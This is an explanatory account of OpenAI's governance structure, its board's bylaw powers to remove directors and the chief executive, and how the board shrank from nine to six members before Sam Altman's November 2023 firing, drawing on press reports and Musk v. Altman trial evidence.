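# Governance tensions at OpenAI before the November 2023 firing of Sam Altman

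## OpenAI's structure, its directors and the evidence about 2023

On 16 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, signed a document removing Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced the decision the next day, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board.

Altman had his job back within a week. The four directors who signed his removal had reasons that dated from well before then. Those reasons are hard to understand without knowing OpenAI's unusual legal structure, which gave a handful of people, most with no financial interest in OpenAI, the power to dismiss the head of one of the world's most valuable startups.

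### A nonprofit in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors' duty is to its purpose. *An Open Letter*, published by Not For Private Gain, whose members later campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the founders feared what would happen if a profit-seeking company developed AGI, and so gave the nonprofit a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. The letter is partisan, but on this point it agrees with what OpenAI wrote when it first took outside investment.

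In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit because training large models required billions of dollars, more than it expected to raise as a charity. OpenAI (2019) described the new company as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so somebody who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. A cap that high matters only if the company succeeds on an enormous scale, which OpenAI said it expected.

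The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, whose first legal duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. The directors of an ordinary business would expect to look after its owners' investment. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. This condition appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

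OpenAI added two rules about directors' financial stakes in the company. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. The rules were relevant from the start because the first investors included the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who was also a director. The announcement did not specify whether a foundation's holding counted as its founder's. The rules also depended on the board knowing what each director owned.

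Microsoft soon became by far the largest backer. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, in exchange for a capped share of future profits. It received no seat on the nonprofit's board. Its licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and the board had the authority to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI.

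The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they could not make Microsoft or the employees accept the decision. Microsoft, the largest funder, had no formal vote on who ran the organisation. However, it supplied much of its investment as computing credits, and OpenAI could not have trained its models without computing capacity on that scale. Employees held equity-like stakes in the capped-profit company and, regardless of the warning in the purple box, stood to lose a lot of money if its value fell.

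By 2023, OpenAI had added a few layers to its structure. The nonprofit controlled a holding company partly owned by employees and other investors. The holding company owned most of the capped-profit company, by then called OpenAI Global, LLC, and Microsoft owned a minority stake. OpenAI later argued in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors at the scale it now needed wanted conventional shares. In October 2025, it abolished the profit caps and turned the company into a public benefit corporation.

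### The people

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Three of the other six left during the year. By autumn the board had three employee directors (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three independent directors (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner), where "independent" means only that they had no job at OpenAI. The nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any director without a meeting.

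| Person | Position in 2023 | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive; director | Co-founder, 2015 |
| Greg Brockman | President; chairman of the board | Co-founder, 2015 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist; director | Co-founder, 2015 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website; director | Board, 2018 |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur; director | Board, 2018 |
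| Helen Toner | Strategy director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; director | Board, 2021 |
| Reid Hoffman | Venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn; director until his departure in 2023 | Board, by March 2019 |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company; director until her departure in 2023 | Board, by March 2019 on OpenAI's own list; some later accounts give 2020 |
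| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman from Texas; director until his departure in 2023 | Board, 2021 |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer; never a director | Staff, 2018; chief technology officer from 2022 |

Musk left the board in February 2018, after the other founders rejected his proposal to take control of OpenAI or fold it into Tesla. Murati had no vote on the board, but she knew the company's daily work better than any independent director could. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had careers elsewhere and got most of their information about OpenAI from the people they were supposed to supervise.

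### What ChatGPT changed

When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in 2019, it employed around 100 people, and its leaders wrote that they could create the most value by working on new technology rather than commercial products. The organisation already had factions, which Altman called "tribes" in a staff email that year that The Atlantic later obtained.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. By 6 November 2023, when Altman spoke at the company's first developer conference, the chatbot had 100 million weekly users. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees and was on course for about $1 billion in annual revenue. Investors valued the company at around $80 billion in October 2023, and at $86 billion in a planned sale of employees' shares led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. Share sales under Altman had tripled the company's valuation.

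The board's formal job had not changed, but it now oversaw a large consumer business with competitors and a release schedule, and it had fewer members than a year earlier. Decisions about when to release a model now had financial consequences. Quarrelling with the chief executive had also become much riskier, because so many people's savings were tied to the company's next valuation.

OpenAI's growth explains why information became such a contentious issue. A board of outsiders could perhaps follow a research laboratory of 100 people through occasional meetings and some reading, but by 2023 OpenAI was moving so fast that it could make important decisions between board meetings. This doesn't show that the growth caused the break with Altman. In their public explanation, the directors cited his candour and did not mention products or revenue.

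### What the evidence is worth

The weakest evidence is the earliest detailed accounts, which newspapers and technology sites published within days of the firing and based largely on interviews with unnamed people. These accounts help establish a rough order of events and suggest what to look for in better sources. They are poor proof of anyone's motives, since many of the people talking were fighting over whether Altman would return. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb and an ally of Altman, had sent a journalist negative information about the board during those days.

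The conflicting reports about Q* (pronounced "Q star") illustrate the problem. On 22 November 2023 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that researchers had written to the board about a potentially dangerous advance in mathematical reasoning, and that the letter was one factor in the firing. The Verge, citing an unnamed source, reported that the board had never received such a letter. A reader can't tell from these two reports alone which is correct.

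Interviews with named people are better evidence than anonymous accounts, because the speakers can be held to what they said. The most important is Toner's May 2024 interview on the podcast The TED AI Show, in which she explained the board's reasons at length for the first time. Unlike most of the anonymous sources, she took part in the board's discussions. But she was also defending the most criticised decision of her career, and nobody cross-examined her. Her account is strong evidence of what she believed and of how the directors who voted with her saw things. Her descriptions of what other people had told the board need support from a document or a second witness.

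After Altman's return, OpenAI commissioned an investigation from the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The investigation settled very little, because OpenAI released no written report and outsiders cannot see which allegations the lawyers examined or what they concluded about them.

The better evidence about 2023 comes from a lawsuit over a different matter. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued Altman, Brockman and the organisation in 2024, first in a California state court and then in a federal one. He alleged that they had betrayed the charity he had funded and enriched themselves. Before an American civil trial, lawyers can demand the other side's internal records and question witnesses under oath in sessions called depositions. The trial, Musk v. Altman, took place in Oakland in April and May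 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the evidence included hundreds of items.

Documents written at the time are the best guide to dates, exact wording and who received what. They are free of hindsight, but their writers had purposes of their own. In autumn 2023, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page document about Altman, known here as the Sutskever memo. It is excellent evidence of what those directors had read before they acted, but much weaker evidence that Altman did everything it describes, because Sutskever wrote it to persuade them. Lawyers also pick their exhibits to win a case, so a message shown without the messages around it may mislead.

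Sworn testimony covers things nobody wrote down, such as conversations and motives. Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie, and opposing lawyers can question them. But the witnesses who testified in 2025 and 2026 were recalling events two or three years old, after heavy press coverage, and a witness who claims not to remember runs little risk of prosecution. For dates and exact wording, messages from 2023 should carry more weight than this later testimony.

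Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) described two weeks of testimony with no decisive document, in which the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". Any witness who called Altman dishonest therefore helped Musk, whatever that witness thought of Musk. The events of 2023 were also relevant to what Musk was asking for, because in April 2026 he added a request that the court remove Altman from OpenAI's board.

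OpenAI gained from testimony that made Musk look like a disappointed rival. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) had accused him of campaigning to destroy it while building a direct competitor, xAI. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that Musk had known about and supported plans for a for-profit arm and sued only once OpenAI threatened his own business. OpenAI also had an interest in anything that made the firing look like a mistake, including evidence that Altman's critics had wanted him to stay.

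Murati's evidence helped both sides, which generally makes a witness easier to believe. Jurors saw her video deposition on 6 May 2026, and AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* summarises it. Her testimony that Altman had sown distrust among senior executives and deceived some of them, "creating chaos", helped Musk. OpenAI benefited from her statements that she had wanted Altman to continue as chief executive and that the turmoil over the leadership had put the company at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

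Several witnesses also had interests outside the courtroom. Murati and Sutskever have both left to found AI companies that compete with OpenAI for researchers and investment. Zilis has four children with Musk. D'Angelo, who signed the document removing Altman, now serves with him on the nonprofit's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. These interests do not make the testimony false, but criticism of Altman would carry more weight from D'Angelo than from a competitor, and a defence of him would carry less.

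On 18 May 2026 the nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk then announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They made no finding on whether Altman had misled his directors, so neither he nor his critics can cite the verdict as vindication. The litigation continued, and in July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust claims and any others that had not yet reached a final judgment (MLex, 2026).

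## The board's power to fire the chief executive, and who understood it

The board's power to dismiss Altman dated from January 2016, when OpenAI was less than a month old and had no product or outside investors. It came from the nonprofit's eleven-page bylaws, which OpenAI filed with California's registry of charities in August 2017. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) contains the bylaws and the shorter certificate of incorporation, which created the nonprofit under Delaware law.

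A majority of directors could remove a director without warning or a formal meeting, but the 2016 text set a stricter rule for removing the chief executive. Four directors could meet that rule without warning only by taking steps in a particular order. The usual press summary was that a majority could act without warning or a formal meeting, with no separate rule for the chief executive. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* said that four people were enough to remove the chief executive. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported that a majority could add or remove board members.

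### The removal rules

A Delaware nonprofit without shareholders can have members instead, who elect the directors and can remove them. The members of a charity might be thousands of subscribers or a single parent organisation. OpenAI's bylaws made each director a member for as long as they served on the board. The same few people therefore held the powers of both directors and members, with a different procedure for each.

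As members, they had the exclusive right to elect directors, set the size of the board (up to seven) and rewrite the bylaws. Elections were due every year and required a majority of the members present, but a director whose term ran out stayed on until the members elected a successor. The members could also remove any director at any time, "with or without cause".

Board members could fire the chief executive at a meeting or by written consent. Written consent required no notice or vote. Members only had to sign and date the consent and deliver it to the organisation, with as many signatures as the votes needed to pass the motion with every member present. On a board of six, four members could therefore act without the other two knowing beforehand.

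A separate article covered officers, including the chief executive. The board could also remove them with or without cause. Removed officers kept any rights under their employment contracts, which usually means they could claim money but not stay in the job.

At a board meeting, a majority of the directors present could fire the chief executive, provided more than half of the board attended. Any two directors could call a meeting and hold it by video, but each director had to receive 48 hours' notice, or four days' if it came by post. The notice had to include the date, place and time but did not have to include the purpose, so a chief executive could learn of a meeting two days ahead without learning that it concerned his job. A director who attended without objecting at the start lost the right to complain about short notice.

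The board could also decide in writing, but only if every director signed. So while Altman was on the board, the others could not dismiss him as chief executive in writing without his agreement, or at a properly called meeting without telling him about it beforehand.

| Decision | Who decides | At a meeting | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a director | The directors, acting as members | Majority of those present, after notice to everyone | Majority of all members, with no notice |
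| Remove the chief executive | The directors, acting as the board | Majority of those present, after notice to everyone | Every director must sign |

Altman could vote on both questions. Each director had one vote, and the bylaws did not bar directors from voting on their own removal. The article on conflicts of interest covered contracts and transactions between OpenAI and its directors or officers, such as a purchase from a business one of them owned. Altman and Brockman therefore counted towards the total number of directors, and the others needed a majority of that total.

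### Why the order mattered

Four directors could avoid giving notice by combining the two procedures. Acting as members, they could first sign a written consent removing Altman and Brockman from the board. As the only remaining directors, all four could then sign a second consent dismissing Altman as chief executive. The bylaws allowed both steps without a meeting.

This may help explain why the directors removed Brockman from the board, although they announced that he would stay on as OpenAI's president. If he had remained a director, a written decision to dismiss Altman would have needed his signature. The directors may also have had other reasons.

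O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, relayed Brockman's account that Altman joined a video meeting at noon on Friday 17 November with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was being fired. If this was a formal board meeting, it was defective under the 2016 bylaws unless Brockman had received notice. But the four directors had signed their document the day before, and a call to tell Altman about a decision already made needed no notice.

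Delaware's General Corporation Law makes the same distinction as the bylaws. Section 141(f) lets a board act without a meeting only if all the directors consent. Section 228 lets the members of a nonprofit act in writing with the minimum number of votes, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, and requires prompt notice afterwards to those who did not sign. Shareholders of ordinary Delaware companies have the same right to act in writing. OpenAI was unusual because its directors held this right, so any majority of the board could expel the minority, whereas directors of an ordinary company generally cannot remove one another because that power belongs to the shareholders.

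One difficulty with relying on the 2016 bylaws is that the certificate of incorporation contradicts them. Article Seven of the certificate reads "The corporation shall not have any members", while the bylaws, adopted four weeks later, make every director a member. Under Delaware law a bylaw cannot override the certificate. If the membership clauses were invalid, so was the quick route for removing directors, because the bylaws let the board itself remove directors only where the certificate permitted it, and the certificate did not. Anyone contesting a removal could have argued this, though the argument was probably not a strong one. Delaware law expects a nonprofit of this kind to have members, and a court might well have read Article Seven as ruling out members other than the directors.

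The bylaws' limit of seven directors is the more serious difficulty. OpenAI named eight directors when it announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, and it had nine by the start of 2023. Either the board had broken its own rules for years or, more likely, the directors had amended the bylaws, in which case they could have changed the removal clauses too.

Later evidence suggests that a majority was still enough in 2023. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, gave expert evidence for Musk at the 2026 trial on how the rules changed with OpenAI's restructuring. According to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), an article in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, his analysis was that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could previously dismiss the chief executive. Since October 2025, dismissal has required two-thirds of the for-profit company's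 nonemployee directors. Musk's side wanted the new rule to look self-serving, but Schizer had no obvious reason to misstate the old threshold. The article is a second-hand summary of his analysis, so it cannot establish whether the notice rules had also changed.

The WilmerHale investigation also supports this view. According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. OpenAI published the summary under a board that had taken Altman back, so the company had little reason to flatter the directors who fired him.

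Since the change in 2025, Altman can no longer vote on his own dismissal, but his opponents need a larger share of the directors who can. The nonprofit can also remove him indirectly, since OpenAI states that the nonprofit can replace the for-profit company's directors at any time. During the restructuring negotiations, Not For Private Gain cited reporting that nobody had yet decided whether the nonprofit's board would be able to fire the new company's directors or executives.

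The bylaws covered only the nonprofit's own officers, and most of OpenAI's staff worked for the capped-profit company beneath it. The board controlled that company through an ownership structure described in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025). The nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the capped-profit company. No investor held a vote at any level that could have stopped the directors from replacing Altman.

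### The checks that OpenAI lacked

At a typical startup, the shareholders elect the directors, and a successful founder is often one of the largest shareholders. Big investors negotiate for board seats, and sometimes for the right to approve a change of chief executive. Shareholders are likely to replace directors who surprise them.

OpenAI's nonprofit had no owners, and its investors held stakes only in the companies beneath it. The Economist described the board as "answerable only to itself". In the days after the firing, one interviewee told Fortune (2023) that usually "the people with the money have a lot to say", but that OpenAI's investors had little formal say in its governance and got their influence from providing the capital.

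Founders of technology companies often keep a special class of shares with extra votes, which is how Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Altman had no such shares and said he had no direct stake in OpenAI, so his job depended on keeping the support of enough directors.

OpenAI's directors chose their own colleagues and successors. At some other charities, an outside body such as a university or a church appoints directors and can decline to reappoint them. The closest thing OpenAI had to an outside appointment involved Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that gave it $30 million in March 2017. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board at the same time. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, guessed that Karnofsky had picked Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, to take over his seat in 2021. Even if he did, the bylaws let only the sitting directors elect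 her and gave Open Philanthropy no power to recall her.

The board was also small. Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo, wrote after the firing that companies of OpenAI's size and consequence mostly have 8 to 15 directors, the BBC reported. On a larger board with the same majority rule, directors seeking to remove the chief executive would have had to persuade more colleagues, and a colleague would have been more likely to warn him.

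OpenAI was a Delaware charity operating in California, so the attorneys general of both states could act if its directors misused charitable assets or abandoned its purpose. They had no role in choosing a chief executive or approving a dismissal. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) called OpenAI's structure "highly bespoke" and unique among Silicon Valley startups.

### What the public could have known

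The nonprofit board's control of OpenAI was always public. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI stated this, named the directors and reproduced a clause from the investors' paperwork confirming that the nonprofit kept control. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine about charities, reported this with some sarcasm about OpenAI's "pure" intentions.

In 2023, OpenAI described the arrangement on a web page called "Our structure", which advised investors to view their money in the spirit of a donation. By June the page also included the sentence "The board determines when we've attained AGI", which Gizmodo later quoted. This power was large and had obvious commercial consequences under the terms of Microsoft's licence. In July, OpenAI named its directors on its website. It had published such lists before, so anyone who had been checking already knew the names.

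Investors received a similar warning in private. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract dated 10 April that year for one of the companies linked to the capped-profit business, opens with a box marked "IMPORTANT". The box contains the familiar rule that the mission comes first and a warning that the company may never make a profit. An investor who read it carefully would have worried about returns, but would have found nothing there about who could replace the management.

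Tax filings were another public source, because American charities list their directors in an annual return, Form 990. The day after the firing, when many people in the technology industry were asking who was on OpenAI's board, Loeber went through its returns along with archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles. He found that OpenAI's own records were inconsistent. The 2019 announcement named Shivon Zilis as a director, but the homepage OpenAI published the same day listed Sue Yoon instead, as did the tax return for that year. Zilis first appeared in the return for 2020.

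The tax returns were also out of date. The most recent one Loeber could find covered 2021 and listed ten people, four of whom had left by November 2023. Anyone relying on it would have been wrong about who could fire Altman and how many votes that took.

Altman himself gave the plainest public statement of the board's power to fire him, in an on-stage interview at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco on 22 June 2023. The Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang said he had an incredible amount of power and asked why people should trust him. "You shouldn't," he answered. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* has the fullest version of what he said next: "No one person should be trusted here. I don't have super voting shares." He went on, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Analytics India Magazine also quotes him as saying that the board needed over time to become democratic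 and include all of humanity.

Altman cited the board's power to fire him as a reason for the public to be comfortable with his own power. If nobody should trust him, someone had to be able to remove him, and he said the board could. The remark is good evidence that he understood the rule, but much weaker evidence that he thought the directors might use it. After the firing, Analytics India Magazine nevertheless cited the interview as proof that Altman "knew that the board might fire him, well in advance".

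At the same event, Altman discussed his lack of equity. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reported that Altman had originally gone without a stake to keep a majority of the board independent of the company. That helped the board comply with OpenAI's 2019 limit on directors' stakes.

Of this public material, only the bylaws explained how a removal would work. By the summer of 2023 they had been on file in California for six years, but few people read a charity's registration papers to find out who runs a technology company. Readers of OpenAI's website that summer could learn that the board was in charge and who sat on it, but not that a majority could expel fellow directors by signing a document.

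### How the press described control in 2023

Articles about OpenAI in 2023 tended to describe someone other than the nonprofit's board as being in charge. In January, after Microsoft announced a new investment that press reports put at $10 billion, the coverage described Microsoft as taking over. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, wrote in Fortune on 26 January that Altman and his team would "effectively have to hand over control" to Microsoft until OpenAI had repaid Microsoft's capital and more. Bove was summarising a feature by Jeremy Kahn, who had seen documents about the deal and wrote that OpenAI was "lending the company to Microsoft".

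Kahn's phrase described where the profits would go. Microsoft was to receive a large share until it reached an agreed return, and in that sense OpenAI was working for Microsoft for a period. A claim on profits does not include a right to choose the chief executive, though readers of the January article could easily have assumed it did.

Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*, reported on 6 June that Altman wanted to "maintain control of OpenAI" and would not list its shares on a stock exchange, because a listing would limit his freedom to make decisions. Altman had told an audience in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI might one day make choices about superintelligence that stock-market investors would find very strange. Staying private kept such investors away, but it left the final say with the nonprofit's directors, and Altman was only one of them.

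Robison's article of 22 June, also in Fortune, came closer. It mentioned, as background to a story about Altman's money, that a nonprofit governed OpenAI and that he sat on its board. The article called him "the world's unofficial A.I. kingpin".

The board became a news story only in the week of the firing. On 13 November Sharon Goldman, a reporter at the technology site VentureBeat, posted that OpenAI's six-member board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that carried her post, described the board as "a committee to determine when AGI is here". Gizmodo followed with an article on the six directors and put Altman "at the top of the list, of course". Four days before the dismissal, reporters were discussing the board's power to decide when AGI had arrived, not its power to fire the chief executive.

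Three of these reports come from one magazine, so they cannot represent all the coverage from 2023. But they show that a reader could easily have followed OpenAI all year and thought of the board as a minor detail. The 2019 announcement was four years old, and Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment and Altman's world tour were much more visible.

The January view also seemed more plausible after the directors had acted. On 20 November, when Altman's return was still in doubt, Fortune (2023) quoted Kahn's argument that OpenAI had essentially handed control to Microsoft by relying on it for most of its cash and computing power, even if no formal rule reflected this. An observer aware of that dependence could have understood the bylaws perfectly and still thought the directors would never dare to use them.

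### Who expected the board to use its power

Altman does not seem to have expected to be fired. In an interview at Davos in January 2024, reported by Fortune (2024), Brad Stone of Bloomberg reminded him of his earlier remark. "The board did that," Altman replied, and he said that immediately after the firing he had not thought he would return. Brockman wrote on the evening of the firing that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened". Both men had an interest in presenting the decision as an ambush, but their behaviour fits what they said. On Thursday 16 November, the day four of his colleagues signed the document removing him, Altman was on a panel at an international business summit in San Francisco.

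Microsoft had good reason to know the rules, having invested billions on terms that left it without a board seat. On the day of the firing, it said publicly that it was committed to Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, and did not dispute the directors' right to appoint her. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was livid and felt blindsided, according to another article in Fortune (2023). "Surprises are bad," he told Bloomberg the following Monday, and signalled that Microsoft would want a bigger role in OpenAI's governance.

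An exhibit from Musk v. Altman, published by Internal Tech Emails, a site for correspondence from court cases, fits that account. On the morning of Sunday 19 November, two days after the firing, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent Nadella and other colleagues a message giving his explanation of why the directors had fired Altman. Microsoft's top executives would probably not have needed that explanation if the board had prepared the company for the decision.

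There is less evidence about what OpenAI's staff understood, though the purple box in their paperwork had at least warned them about their equity. Goldman's report of 13 November grew out of an OpenAI employee's reply to critics who thought the company was too close to Microsoft. The employee pointed out that six directors, none of them from Microsoft, would decide when AGI had arrived. This person knew that the board had real authority and found it reassuring. Nothing in the reply suggests the employee worried that the directors might use that authority against Altman within the week.

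The best clue to what investors understood before the firing is the $86 billion valuation they accepted in the planned share sale led by Thrive Capital. They probably would not have accepted so high a price if they had thought the directors were likely to remove the chief executive before the sale closed. They could have obtained the bylaws from a public registry. They may have considered the risk of a sudden dismissal and judged it small, or they may not have thought about it.

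## How the board fell from nine directors to six

At the start of 2023, OpenAI had nine directors, and removing one took five votes. By mid-July, three had left without being replaced, and four votes were enough. Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis left because of their ties to competing AI companies, and Will Hurd left to run for president. Altman reportedly insisted that Hoffman leave, and Zilis has said under oath that she resigned after a phone call from Altman.

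### How the outsiders got their seats

The six directors who had not founded OpenAI joined the board between 2018 and 2021. Hoffman had invested in OpenAI and advised it since 2015, and according to Loeber, Hoffman's LinkedIn profile listed him as a director from March 2018. D'Angelo, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, joined that April, two months after OpenAI said it would fill the gap left by Musk. McCauley first appears in OpenAI's tax return for 2018, but Loeber found nothing about when or why she joined.

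Zilis testified that Altman invited her to join the board, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. Brockman had once offered her the job of chief operating officer, but she thought OpenAI was too young to need one and offered to advise it for ten hours a week without pay. Hurd, who had served three terms in Congress, joined the board in May 2021. OpenAI (2021) said it needed expertise in public policy as well as technology.

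The best-documented appointment is Holden Karnofsky's, though he had left the board by 2023. His seat came with a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which would pay $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Under the grant's terms, Karnofsky would become a director and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger arrangement because it expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money.

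Open Philanthropy also disclosed that in 2017 Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela married, and she and Dario later helped found Anthropic, a competing AI company. According to Loeber, Karnofsky resigned from the board in autumn 2021, citing this potential conflict of interest. Loeber found no announcement from the time and estimated the date from when Karnofsky's name disappeared from OpenAI's website, between October and November.

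Toner joined on 8 September 2021, probably while Karnofsky was still a director. The timing fits Loeber's guess that Karnofsky picked her, though the grant's three years had ended in 2020. OpenAI (2021) mentioned her time at Open Philanthropy in its announcement and quoted Altman praising her understanding of AI around the world "with an emphasis on safety". Brockman said he valued her thinking about long-term risks.

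### Reid Hoffman

Hoffman announced his departure in a LinkedIn post in early March 2023. His venture capital firm, Greylock, was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, such as the presentation generator Tome. He wrote that by leaving he could "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues" for OpenAI and the companies he had backed (Malay Mail, 2023). He said OpenAI had avoided conflicts so far. He also wrote that the board had always monitored his involvement for conflicts, according to Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board*.

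Tome was an OpenAI customer. Hoffman had a more serious conflict of interest with Inflection AI, a company he had co-founded that was building technology similar to OpenAI's. Inflection released a chatbot called Pi in May 2023.

Two days after Altman's firing, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) gave a different account of Hoffman's exit. Citing unnamed people familiar with the situation, it reported that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant about it. One of these people said Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people that the company existed largely to help its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Altman did not respond to Semafor's questions, and Hoffman declined to comment.

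The two accounts are compatible, because Hoffman could have had a real conflict of interest and still thought that resigning was excessive. His public remark that OpenAI had avoided conflicts so far is weak evidence that he thought the existing arrangement was working. But Semafor's sources were anonymous and spoke during a fight over Altman's job, so the claim that Altman forced Hoffman out is plausible but not established.

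It is also unclear when Hoffman left. Loeber noticed that Hoffman's LinkedIn profile gave January 2023 as his last month on the board, but Semafor reported that Altman asked him to leave in the spring. If the profile is right, OpenAI had nine directors only for the first few weeks of the year, and the public learned of the change at least a month late. The profile is weak evidence, though, because people fill these in themselves, often from memory.

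### Shivon Zilis

Zilis met Musk in 2016 through her work advising OpenAI, and from 2017 she worked for him across Tesla, Neuralink and his other AI interests. When Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, she texted him to ask whether to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing or start to distance herself. He told her to stay close and said he planned to try to recruit several OpenAI staff to Tesla. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reproduces a CNN report of these messages, which became evidence at the trial.

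Altman invited her to join the board after this exchange. Nothing suggests that he had seen the messages, but her job with Musk was no secret, and she had relayed messages between the founders for years. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports her testimony that Musk and the others "were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". Altman may have thought it useful to have a director whom Musk trusted.

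In 2021, while she was a director, Zilis had twins with Musk through IVF. She had signed a confidentiality agreement and told nobody who the father was, including her family. In July 2022, Business Insider was about to report from court documents that the twins were Musk's. Zilis testified that she called her father and then Altman (Lopatto, 2026, *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability*).

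Witnesses disagree about how Brockman found out about the twins. Zilis testified that she told both Altman and Brockman after the journalists contacted her, Piedmont Exedra reported. Brockman testified that he learned of it from the news, then spoke to Zilis and was reassured when she described the relationship as "platonic". The board discussed whether she should remain a director and decided to keep her. Brockman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit and had a reason to suggest that Zilis had misled the board, but her testimony confirms that the directors knew about the twins from July 2022 and kept her on.

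She left about eight months later, on 23 March 2023 according to Loeber. The Information first reported her departure, citing her LinkedIn profile and an unnamed person, and noted that Musk had recently been criticising ChatGPT's content controls. In November, Loeber wrote that her reasons were unknown, though people speculated that they involved the children.

Evidence from the lawsuit better explains Zilis's resignation. "Have to resign OpenAI board btw," she texted a friend in February 2023, according to LexBlog's *Elon Musk's partner Shivon Zilis testifies about their 4 children* (2026). She explained that Musk's "effort has become well known". That effort became xAI, which Musk started in March 2023, according to OpenAI's timeline. "When the father of your babies starts a competitive effort", she wrote, and plans to recruit from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done". She said she was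 "bummed" because the seat had let her keep contributing while raising children. The friend suggested that Musk put her on the new company's board.

In her deposition, Zilis said Altman had phoned and told her he had heard that Musk was starting a competing venture. She replied that if it was true, "this is the time to resign". Lopatto reported that at the trial in May 2026, Zilis no longer remembered the call. The deposition is more believable, since the texts from the time give the same reason for resigning.

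In the deposition she sounded as if Altman's news might have been new to her. But she had written that the effort "has become well known", so she probably knew about it before it was. OpenAI's lawyers argued that she had known of Musk's plans while she was a director, and Lopatto, who watched her testify, found it impossible to believe otherwise. If they are right, she knew that OpenAI's former co-chairman was preparing to compete with it and hire its staff, and she did not tell Altman.

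Zilis denied that her loyalties were divided. She told the court she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity" and had not discussed her work at OpenAI with Musk once she was on the board. OpenAI's lawyers showed her a text in which she had told him that Microsoft was not in control under its deal with OpenAI. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) quotes her reply that the message was "not in my neurons". The article does not date the text, which may have been sent before she joined the board.

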